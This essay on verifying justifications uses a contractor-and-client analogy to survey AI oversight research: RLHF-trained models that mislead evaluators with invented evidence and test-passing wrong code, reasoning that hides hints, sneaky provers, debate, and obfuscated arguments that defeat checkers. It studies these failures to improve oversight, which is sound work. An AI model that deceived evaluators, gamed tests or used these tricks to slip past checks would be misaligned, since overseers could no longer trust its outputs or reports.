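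Later systems often failed a much simpler check. In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, Kevin Wu and colleagues audited the sources that seven language models cited when answering 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of responses. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Newer models may well do better. A reader could have caught these failures by opening the links, but opening links wouldn't expose a contractor who had chosen her sources selectively.

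### Asking until someone agrees

The contractor doesn't have to distort what anyone said. She can simply keep phoning. Suppose the treatment is unsafe, but each specialist independently has a probability of 0.2 of saying something that supports a "yes". If she phones ten of them, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

The questioner's chance of finding a supporter is 49% with three specialists and 99% with twenty. She needs five calls on average, which take less than two hours at twenty minutes each. The quotation she hands in is genuine, and the specialist will confirm it if the client phones him. An AI agent can run a hundred searches in the time she needs for one call.

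The same remark is much weaker evidence when she has picked it from ten specialists' replies. Suppose each specialist would support a "yes" with probability 0.8 if the treatment were safe and 0.2 if it were unsafe, and the client initially considers the two equally likely. A supportive remark from one specialist chosen at random should raise his confidence that the treatment is safe to 80%. If he knows that she phoned ten and reported only a favourable reply, his confidence should rise only to 53%, because she would probably have found such a reply even if the treatment were unsafe.

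Selecting the best of many attempts can help. Labellers preferred the highest-scoring of 64 WebGPT answers to a single attempt 68% of the time. But if the score favours convincing references over representative ones, each extra attempt is another chance to find a misleading reference.

The obvious remedy is to require the full record of whom she asked, what she asked and what they replied. If only two of the ten specialists support a "yes", the client can see that the other eight do not. On the same assumptions, that result is 4,096 times more likely if the treatment is unsafe than if it is safe. If he accepts a "yes" only when at least six of the ten support it, an unsafe treatment passes less than 1% of the time, compared with 89% when a single good quotation is enough. He wrongly rejects only about 3% of safe treatments.

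These figures are too optimistic if the specialists' opinions are not independent. Specialists who all rely on the same trial report will tend to make the same mistake, so agreement among eight of them may be little better evidence than one opinion. The record must also be complete, and the contractor could omit whole phone calls as well as individual remarks. The client needs a log that the contractor can't edit, perhaps by having her make her calls through his switchboard. This is easier to arrange for an AI agent because software can record every search, and Nakano and colleagues list the ability to inspect the whole browsing process among WebGPT's advantages.

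A complete log can still be one-sided. The contractor chooses whom to call, and she may already know who the optimists are. She also chooses the wording, and "You didn't see anything worrying, did you?" invites a different reply from "What did you see?" Someone also has to read the log, which is much of the work the client was paying to avoid. He could read a random part of it, or pay an opponent to look for what the report left out.

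### Written reasoning

If the contractor submits her reasoning, the client can check whether each step follows from the last. But she can use a language model to write a page of fluent steps with almost no effort, so the value of this check depends on whether the client would notice a bad step.

He may also wonder whether she really reached her answer by these steps. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, separate these two concerns. An explanation describes how a model reasoned, whether or not it reasoned well, whereas a solution is *legible* if someone else can verify that it is correct, however the model arrived at it.

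For some steps, it is enough that the client can check what the contractor wrote. Suppose she writes that three of the 4,000 patients in the trial had liver damage, and that four would be normal in a group of that size. The client can look up both figures, and if they are right, it hardly matters whether the contractor first believed "yes" for a worse reason. But if she writes that she weighed the liver specialist's doubts and found them minor, he has only her word that she weighed them.

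In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far such accounts can be trusted. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument about the subject matter but not what had changed the answer. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

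### Training a model to pass the check

A contractor who reports to the same client every week will learn which reports the client accepts. In training, AI models learn what their evaluators accept much faster. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In another task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

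The reward in training stood in for human approval. For the passages, the researchers tried a general reward model, based on the preferences of ordinary chatbot users, and a specific one, based on people's judgements of answers and arguments like these. The evaluators had a reason to be careful, since they earned $3 for a correct judgement about a passage and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
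|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. After training with the general reward, evaluators rejected 30% of wrong answers, down from 53%, although they used their full three minutes both times. In the contractor model's terms, training lowered *d* without making the evaluators careless.

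The models made up evidence even before training, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and after training it was more persuasive. One model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained models also contradicted themselves less and picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. These fragments could fool even an evaluator who looked them up.

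Wen and colleagues also trained models using a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the misleading behavior. A detector that reads a model's internal activity did little better than chance at spotting the misleading programs, though the same approach had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

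The experiment gave evaluators little time to read a long passage and used small models, with about 7 billion parameters. More time would probably help the evaluators. But the client has no medical training, and some of the reports he receives may be harder to judge than a short story.

Kirchner and colleagues tried to improve the model and the check together. A large model, the *prover*, wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a smaller one, the *verifier*, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. The researchers told the prover to be "helpful" in half the cases, rewarding it for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and "sneaky" in the other half, rewarding it for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. After each round, they retrained the verifier from scratch, adding the prover's latest solutions to its training examples.

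The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect one that a similar prover can devise. In the contractor model, that means *e* = 0 and *d* = 1. No real verifier achieves this, but as the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to find errors that the verifier would accept. People given 45 seconds per solution also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, even though the training used only a machine verifier. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, though that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

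One of the tests resembles the client's payment scheme. The researchers trained a prover only to raise the verifier's score, whether or not its solutions were correct. They counted the attack as a success if fewer than 20% of the solutions were correct. Against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's training compute, the attack kept succeeding until round 4. Against a verifier ten times larger, it did not succeed after the first round within the training time allowed.

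However, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although they can't rule out poor tuning as the cause. This is a reason to be wary of having one copy of a model check another. Their method also needs an answer key for training, and the client doesn't have one.

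### What the demand costs in good answers

A prover that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for correctness solved the most problems. But its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions stayed easy to check but were less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". They suggest that a model might avoid this loss by working out the answer by any method and then writing a separate proof for the checker.

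Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, let the designer choose how much weight to give each goal. They trained an AI agent to choose treatments for patients with sepsis, using the reward

(1 − λ)*r*ᵉ + λ*r*ᵈ,

where *r*ᵉ depends on how the patient fares. The other term, *r*ᵈ, depends on whether a judge finds the treatment better justified than the choice of an agent trained on outcomes alone. When λ is 0, only outcomes count, and when it is 1, only the judge's opinion does. They report that adding the judge's opinion produced treatments that the judge strongly preferred, "while hardly sacrificing any performance".

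This loss was small, but the judge was a neural network standing in for a human. The agents arguing before it could select true measurements from the patient's record but couldn't invent evidence. The loss could be larger with the contractor. Her best evidence for a "yes" may be a statistical argument that the client can't follow. She then has to use a simpler, weaker one or abstain, and he loses an answer that her findings did support.

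### Tests that anyone can run

A client can test a program without following an argument, by running it and checking whether the output is right. But a pass shows only that the program works on the cases he tried. If a faulty program fails on 5% of inputs, three random tests will miss the fault 86% of the time. Even 34 tests, the average per problem in the benchmark that Wen and colleagues used, will miss it 17% of the time. He would need 90 tests to bring that below 1%.

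A wrong answer is more likely to pass a check if whoever produces it can predict the check. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, although the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the trained model's program got past the evaluator despite passing only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% and did not get past the evaluator.

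The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests, which the model had learned to pass. They spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes.

Many varied tests that the questioner can't predict would make a justification harder to forge. Computers can run such tests easily, so programming is one of the better places to demand a justification. The client's question about the treatment has no such test. The closest would be another clinical trial, which would take years and cost far more than $3,000.

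### Formal proofs

A formal proof covers every case at once. Mathematicians can write one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The computer rejects any proof with a gap, so faking a proof of a given formal statement is normally no easier than writing a real one.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the question they asked. If a slip makes it about whole numbers that are both greater than five and less than five, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about them, because no such numbers exist. Even the people who write test problems make translation mistakes. Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, lists a version of the miniF2F problem set with corrections to its formal statements. If anyone managed to formalise the question of whether the treatment is safe, a forged justification would be easiest to hide in the definition of "safe".

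OpenAI's recent mathematics releases include proofs with and without this protection. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalisation. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated a central argument and a construction used in two further papers, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

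Lean can catch a sign error that breaks an argument. Without Lean, a small number of experts have to do the checking. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented the company's attempts at ten research problems and warned that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean verification. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs that Lean has not verified.

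Selective reporting affects the two groups differently. In August, OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean proof. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company didn't say how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. That number would help people judge how good the model is, but it has no bearing on whether the ten theorems are true, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many other attempts failed.

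When a proof is unformalised, failed attempts matter because some can pass for successes. The October manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Suppose, for illustration, that the model failed on 3,600 of them, and that whoever chose what to publish mistook one in fifty of those failures for a success. The release would then contain 72 false results and at most 400 true ones.

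Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results. OpenAI gave statistics on the problems it attempted and estimates of the computing power, but did not publish the prompts. Sutherland wants it to publish the unsolved problems too. That would come closer to the full record the client should demand from the contractor, but reading it all would be a problem here as well. OpenAI needed a document of about 40 pages to guide readers through what it did publish.

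A Lean proof can also be sound without showing that the accompanying paper is correct. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a Lean formalisation. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The computer check therefore does not cover the argument that mathematicians can read. Hansen thinks that the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs.

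## How an opponent is meant to expose an unsupported answer

Many forged justifications pass because the client lacks the time or knowledge to spot them. He won't notice that the contractor has cut the liver specialist's remark in half, but another liver specialist probably would. Debate gives such a specialist a reason to read the report closely by rewarding him for showing the client what is wrong with it.

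In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI agents each state an answer and then exchange a fixed number of short statements before the judge picks a winner. The game is *zero-sum*, so whatever one side gains, the other loses.

### Narrowing the dispute

In the contractor's case, the client is the judge, and he hires an opponent who knows some medicine. The contractor writes "yes" and supports it with three claims: the trials were large enough, nobody had heart trouble, and the treatment doesn't damage the liver. The opponent attacks only the claim about the liver. The contractor replies that the specialist saw no damage in the first month, and the opponent answers that this kind of damage takes three months to appear. The client couldn't have judged the whole report, but now he only has to decide whether the contractor has any results from the third month or later.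 If she has none, she loses, even if her other two claims are good.

Competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any of the other side's arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues instead let a debater win by defeating a single claim, because otherwise the two sides would have to go through every claim and the judge would have to follow it all. This single-claim rule works less well for a report that combines several weak pieces of evidence, since none of them is supposed to be decisive. For such reports, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater has overstated that confidence.

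Their central assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the contractor model, the opponent should raise *d*, the chance that the client rejects a forgery, without raising *e*, the chance that he rejects honest work. An opponent who can make any report look bad raises both. They acknowledge that whether the assumption holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

In one example of the process, two agents debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the judge stopped listening as soon as he felt sure, his choice could depend on when he stopped. The debate therefore ends only when one side has nothing left to say that would change his mind.

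A debate tests the contractor's inquiry only if some of the claims debated are about that inquiry. If she phones nobody, guesses "yes" and happens to be right, an opponent who argues for "no" will lose, as he should. To expose her, he needs her to have made a claim such as "I asked all three specialists about the third month", which he can check by phoning them. The client should therefore make her state what she did as well as what she concluded, and let the opponent win by showing that she didn't do it.

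### Reaching one false claim among 1,024

Narrowing the dispute saves the most time when a report is long. Suppose an answer rests on two claims, each of which rests on two more, and so on for ten levels, ending in 1,024 elementary claims. Checking them all at a minute each would take the client about 17 hours. If one is false and he checks ten at random, he has about a 1% chance of finding it. An opponent who knows which one is false can lead him to it in ten steps, because each step halves the number of claims still in dispute.

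For this to work, the contractor has to commit to an answer at every level. Suppose a trial had 1,024 patients and she reports that three of them had liver damage, but the records show four. The opponent asks how many of her three were among the first 512 patients and how many were among the rest. Her two numbers must add up to three and the true ones add up to four, so at least one of hers is too low. He picks a half where her number is too low and asks her to divide it again. After ten rounds she is claiming that one particular patient had no liver damage, and the client reads that patient's record.

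Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. The judge only has to add and subtract as the ranges shrink, then check whether a single number is prime. Counting the primes below 2^100, a 31-digit number, takes about a hundred steps.

The contractor can't escape by changing her story halfway, because a debater who switches arguments loses. The opponent has to commit to a claim too. In another example, one agent says that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is at Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. If the other side defends that lemma, the agent can't then blame an earlier step, because it has already called this the *first* mistake. The opponent must also know where the error is, since someone who knows only that the report contains one can't tell which half to pick.

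*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper, shows how little the judge has to read. In a computation made up of simple logical steps, one debater writes down the result of every step, and the other points to a single step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location of that step, its claimed result and its two inputs. For *m* steps, that is at most log₂(*m*) + 3 bits, or yes-or-no entries, which is 13 when *m* is 1,024. Little improvement is possible, because the judge must read at least ten bits if the answer depends on 1,024 separate facts.

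Only the judge has less work to do. Somebody still has to write out the 1,024 steps, and the opponent has to find the bad one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misreads an entry. The client's questions also don't come divided into logical steps, so the contractor would have to divide them, and she might do it badly or misleadingly.

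### What a second voice adds in theory

To show what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that must finish in a reasonable time (technically, *polynomial time*), and they let the debaters compute without limit.

If there is only one agent, it can submit an answer with evidence, which the program checks. This is enough for the class of problems called *NP*, where an answer may be hard to find but is easy to confirm given the right evidence. For example, a very large sudoku may take ages to fill in, but a completed grid is quick to check. A contractor is in the same position when the client checks their justification without anyone else's help.

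Some questions don't seem to have evidence that is short enough to check. For example, a proof that White can force a win in a board game would have to cover every reply Black could make. But two perfect players can settle the question by playing one game, and the judge only has to know the rules. When the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debate can settle any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes everything in NP, and computer scientists generally believe that it includes far more.

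This is an upper limit on what debate could do, and Irving and colleagues call the comparison only an analogy. It assumes that both sides play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes on the small point left to him. They hope that a human can check a short inference without understanding all the words in it. The client might not know what an enzyme does, but he can see that if every drug in a class blocks it and the treatment is in that class, the treatment blocks it. Irving and colleagues admit that readers will probably feel uneasy about relying on this.

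Abram Demski doubts that the analogy is much use for messier questions. In the discussion under his essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he imagines someone planning a travelling salesman's route with an AI adviser. Whenever the adviser uses words like "democratic" or "peaceful", the planner approves the route without checking the distances. The first argument that a judge like this planner hears may be the one that manipulates him best. Demski therefore sees the later rounds mainly as a way of correcting the judge's errors, so they may not let the judge answer harder questions at all.

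### Evasion, shifting meanings and separated copies

Human debaters caused other problems in the trials that Barnes and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019. Most of the later trials used short, confusing physics puzzles, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer over 90% of the time within ten minutes. In the early, free-form debates, smart and motivated judges were unreliable even after about an hour.

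One reason was that the dishonest debater didn't have to engage with questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had a varying density. The other debater asked what "varying" meant and then asked a new question, to stall and take control of the conversation. Dishonest debaters also framed problems misleadingly and then made claims that were individually true, which left the honest side only attacking.

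The researchers responded with structured rounds. Both debaters simultaneously present arguments of two to four claims each, then list objections to each other's argument. A debater must either concede or contest each objection. The next round covers only one contested objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. As a precaution, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which contested objection to pursue.

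This made it harder for a dishonest debater to change the subject, but they could still change what a word meant. One argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, making the water spill over. If "the iceberg" means the remaining ice, it does displace more water, but that doesn't imply a spill. If it means the ice and the air together, the amount displaced doesn't change. The debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step was attacked, and the honest side had at most 250 characters to explain the trick. A rule making ambiguity a losing offence wouldn't have solved this, because with so little space the honest debater was bound to be ambiguous too.

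The proposed remedy is *cross-examination*. A debater may question copies of the other debater as it was when it made the statement, and the copies can't communicate with each other. A copy doesn't know how the argument has developed since then, so it can't tailor the statement's meaning to the current attack. If the copies all give the same meaning, the honest debater attacks whichever step is false under that meaning. If they disagree, it shows the judge the contradiction. The judge sees only the answers that a debater chooses to quote, not the rest of the questioning.

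In a debate about prime numbers, the dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, including two "between 5 and 10". There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. Under cross-examination, the debater has to say whether "between" includes 5. If it does, the total of five counts 5 twice. If it doesn't, 7 is the only prime in the range, and the claim of two is false.

In theory, the separated copies extend the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class whose evidence can be far too long for anyone to read. A debater who has to answer consistently about any part of that evidence has in effect committed to all of it.

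People can't be copied the way AI models can, so Barnes and colleagues designed a substitute for debates between humans, though they hadn't tested it. One member of each two-person team leaves the room and later answers the same question as their partner, after seeing only the earlier part of the debate. A team wins if it can tell which of the other team's answers came from the absent partner. The client could get some of the same effect by making the contractor define "liver damage" in writing before she knows which claim the opponent will attack.

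The judge in these trials was also told to assume that one debater was perfectly honest, so that he could accept whatever both sides agreed on. This is risky with a hired opponent, who may have raised no objection because he didn't read the report.

### When checking stops being worthwhile

The opponent has a moral hazard problem of his own, because checking takes effort and the client can't see whether he has done it. Extending the contractor model shows how much this matters. Suppose that checking a report costs the opponent *k*, that he finds a forgery with probability *r* if there is one, and that the client then pays him *b*. If a share *q* of the answers are forged, checking one earns him

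*qrb* − *k*

on average, so he stops checking once *q* falls below *k*/(*rb*). With *k* = 2, *r* = 0.8 and *b* = 50, the threshold is 2/40, or 5%. In the units used earlier, that is $60 of work for a possible $1,500.

So the opponent can't eliminate forgery. If contractors forge fewer than 5% of answers, he stops checking, and forging starts to pay again. At the original premium of 60, a contractor who finds nothing will abstain only if her chance of being caught is at least 55%. The opponent catches 80% of the forgeries he checks, so he has to check about 69% of answers, assuming the client catches none himself. When he checks at that rate and 5% of answers are forged, neither side gains by changing its behaviour. About 2% of the answers the client accepts are then unsupported, which is much better than the 29% in the earlier example with a weak check.

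A larger bounty makes checking worthwhile at a lower rate of forgery. If *b* is 500, he keeps checking until only 0.5% of answers are forged. But he doesn't check more often in the long run, because the rate of checking needed to deter the contractor depends on what she stands to gain and lose.

Designers of blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers, call this problem the *verifier's dilemma*. To save computing costs, some systems let one party do a calculation off the blockchain and post the result, which others can challenge. A successful challenger's reward comes out of the deposit of whoever posted the false result. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) models such a system as a game between an asserter and a checker, and in its only equilibrium both randomise. In the paper's payoffs, checking costs the checker *C*, catching a false claim earns *R*, and missing one loses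 *L*, so checking is worthwhile as long as false claims make up at least *C*/(*R* + *L*) of the total. With a cost of 2, a reward of 50 and a loss of 50, the threshold is 2%, compared with 4% if the checker lost nothing by missing a false claim. An opponent who stands to lose from a missed false claim will therefore keep checking when false claims are rarer.

An opponent might also complain without checking. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) allows for this by separating the decision to search for errors from the decision to challenge. Suppose the client investigated every complaint himself and always found the truth. With 5% of answers forged, the opponent would earn 2.5 on average from a blind complaint and nothing, after costs, from checking first. The client could make blind complaints unprofitable by charging the opponent 3 for each one that fails. The rules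 of debate also help, because the opponent has to name the false claim and is unlikely to guess it among 1,024.

If the client hires several opponents and pays only the first to object, the others may do good work without being paid. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) examines whether a system can deter false claims without honest challengers losing money, and finds that this is generally easier when several challengers can win.

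AI agents in training may face a similar cycle even if checking takes almost no effort. Irving and colleagues worry that two agents could learn to be honest, then forget how to point out lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then return to lying and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents this. The client could do something similar by planting known forgeries, so that at least 5% of the reports the opponent sees are always forged.

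### Scoring the two sides

The designer of a zero-sum debate still has to choose how to score the result. If only winning counts, a debater who is losing has little reason to avoid a wild claim. If she has a 10% chance of winning as things stand and a 20% chance if she bluffs, she will bluff, even if failure would leave her looking much worse. Irving and colleagues suggest letting the judge give one side any score between −1 and 1 and the other side its negative, so that a failed bluff scores lower than a narrow defeat. The judge then has to decide the margin of victory as well as the winner.

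*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a version of debate that scores debaters by the judge's confidence. Each debater defends one of two answers. If the judge ends up 75% confident in one answer, its defender gets a small reward and the other debater gets a small penalty. The judge can also stay at 50-50 when one side has clearly argued better but hasn't given fully satisfactory evidence. This suits the client, who doesn't want to accept a "yes" just because the opponent argued poorly, but it will leave some questions unresolved.

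Bowman doesn't expect this version to work when the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human to follow. Irving and colleagues aim to handle those cases too, by having the judge see only one path through the argument.

They also want the judge to reward abstention if the abstainer can defend it. If one agent says that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, the other can win by showing that Bali has an advantage that nothing about Alaska offsets. This addresses the idle contractor who collects her 40 for "I found nothing", because the opponent can win by finding the support she should have found.

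Irving and colleagues reject a scheme that would reward both sides when both are honest, because the designer has no independent way to recognise honesty. Two agents could earn the joint reward by telling the same consistent lies, and neither would have a reason to expose the other.

Demski nevertheless proposed payoffs that aren't zero-sum. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the judge scores each turn as it happens. A player who seems to refute the previous argument gets +1, and the player who made that argument gets −2. The debate may end at random after any turn. The aim is to make a beaten player concede. Suppose she replies dishonestly instead and gets +1. The debate then ends with probability *p*, and otherwise the other side refutes her. If the penalty were one point, she would gain 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p* on average, so she would always do better by lying. With a penalty of two points,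 she gains 2*p* − 1 on average, which is negative when *p* is below one half.

The essay quotes an objection from Vojtěch Kovařík to departing from zero-sum payoffs. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain, and pointing it out would raise his chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. He will point it out if a confused judge declares a draw, but not if confusion makes both sides lose. Kovařík worries that any similar change gives debaters a shared interest in not pointing out each other's flaws. Demski grants that this is relevant to his own scheme when the players aren't already honest, because each successful attack lowers their combined score by one point, and that score is highest if they never attack.

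Rohin Shah made a related argument in the comments: a player could open with a lie, and the other might concede even with a true refutation available, for fear that the judge would fall for a false reply to it. With scores of +1 and −2, refuting is worthwhile only if the chance of the judge being fooled is below one half. If every true argument has a false reply that fools the judge, no scoring rule can single out honesty, because the players see no difference between honesty and dishonesty. Demski eventually acknowledged that the benefit he claimed needs "pretty weird assumptions under which debate looks pretty doomed overall". He still hoped that honest refutations might be easier to find during training than dishonest ones.

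### Making both sides bet

Paul Christiano has suggested saving the client's time by having the contractor and her opponent bet on what the client would conclude if he heard them both out. If the contractor won't bet on her report at even odds, the client can reject it without reading further. If she bets and the opponent won't, the client can accept it.

Sometimes both will bet, even at unfavourable odds. Suppose each is willing to risk $200 to win $100, because each thinks the chance of winning is at least two thirds. The client takes both bets. He collects $200 from the loser, pays the winner $100, and keeps the remaining $100 as compensation for hearing the argument, whichever way he decides. Since he profits from their disagreement, they have a reason to phone another specialist together before bringing it to him.

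The two sides can bet on each supporting claim in the same way, such as whether the remark attributed to the liver specialist fairly summarizes what he said. The client hears a dispute only if both sides are willing to stake enough on it. In a long argument, they can stake minutes of the client's attention instead of dollars, and a side that runs out of minutes can make no further claims.

Bets do little to protect a client who is easy to fool, because they are bets on what he will believe. A contractor who is sure she can persuade him will bet on a forgery. The opponent also still has to check the report, since he can't tell which bets to take without reading it. As with the bounty, he will read it only if forgeries are common enough for his expected winnings to justify the effort.

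### Paying for what the information was worth

A more direct approach is to pay for each piece of information according to how much it improves the client's decision. But the information's apparent value can fall when the client learns more. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example in which the evaluator initially assigns an event a probability of 10%. One fact raises this to 40%, while the same fact with its context raises it only to 20%. By their definition of value, the fact alone appears worth about seven times as much as the fact with its context. If the evaluator pays immediately after inspection, the seller will therefore leave out the context, as the contractor left out the second half of the liver specialist's remark.

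Their remedy is to let the buyer look for information about the information before paying. In the market version, a language model inspects the offers on the buyer's behalf and can consult the market again about whether each is worth buying. The model must remember what it learns. Suppose it is choosing between rice and legumes for dinner, and it learns that rice is unhealthy, that raw legumes are toxic, and that boiling removes the toxins. If it uses the fact about boiling only to assess the warning about toxins and then forgets that fact, it will choose the rice. In their protocol, the buyer therefore keeps everything it has bought until the final decision.

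That version suits information that somebody already has. For AI models that have to produce it, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose that copies of the same model speak in turn. After each message, the evaluator notes what he would now decide. Once no copy expects to gain by adding anything, he uses everything he has learned to estimate how much each change of mind was worth. He rewards the copy responsible by that amount, minus a deduction for the message. A copy that quoted half of the liver specialist's remark would lose its reward when the next one supplied the rest. In equilibrium, the first copy therefore gives information that no later copy can profitably add to, and the others stay silent.

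The copies' rewards don't sum to zero, so a fixed number of them could collude to raise their total reward. The designers want to leave the number of copies open, because the possibility that an additional copy will expose the collusion should discourage it.

They also show that their scheme can suppress the truth. Suppose the client initially thinks he shouldn't buy the treatment. A cheap message would correctly show that he should, but another cheap message appears to refute it. Answering that refutation costs 100, while the right decision is worth only 1 more to him than the wrong one. No copy will spend 100 to earn 1, so the first copy expects to lose the argument and doesn't send the correct message. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss from such cases is at most some measure of the cost of defending the right answer.

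## When the opponent cannot expose it

In the search through 1,024 claims, the opponent needs only ten steps because he always knows which half contains the false one. Suppose instead that he knows only that the conclusion is wrong. He has seen patients whose livers failed on the treatment, but the contractor's report is long, every page looks plausible, and he can't tell where the error is. If he guesses a half at each step, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim. Even after a hundred such debates, the client would have only about a 9% chance of having seen it.

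### Errors that nobody can find

An argument like this, known to contain an error that neither side can locate, is called an *obfuscated argument*. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020, after further debates about physics puzzles at OpenAI. By then they had rules against evasion and shifting meanings, but no fix for obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every puzzle they had been studying.

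The contractor doesn't have to know where the error is either. Suppose the treatment is unsafe and she wants to argue that it is safe. She picks a statement that is as likely to be true as false, such as "the trial's liver readings were accurate". She then claims that the readings were accurate and that, if they were, the treatment is safe. Exactly one of these two claims is false (logicians count an "if" claim as true whenever its condition is false), but someone who knows nothing about the readings can only guess which. She supports each claim with two more built in the same way. After ten levels she has 1,024 claims, one of which is false, and nobody has a reason to suspect any of them more than the others.

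*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from cryptography. A computer can quickly show that a large number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time if the number is the product of two large random primes. A debater who falsely calls such a number prime can divide the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which.

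When nobody has found the error in a long report, neither of two rules lets the client separate forgeries from honest work. If he accepts every report without a proven error, long fabrications are profitable. He rejects this one with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so with the contractor model's numbers, the contractor would have to stand to lose about $870,000 on a $3,000 job before any premium could keep her honest. If he instead rejects a report whenever the opponent insists that it contains an error, the opponent can insist on this for every long report. The client then rejects honest reports that need 1,024 claims as often as forged ones.

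Spot checks hardly help, because 1,023 of the fabricated report's steps are sound, as are all of the honest report's. Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs of an obfuscated argument. Such arguments are long and depend on every step, but many honest arguments share these features. Obfuscated arguments also don't reflect how their author reached the answer, but the same is true when an honest expert who relies on experience has to construct a separate argument for a layperson.

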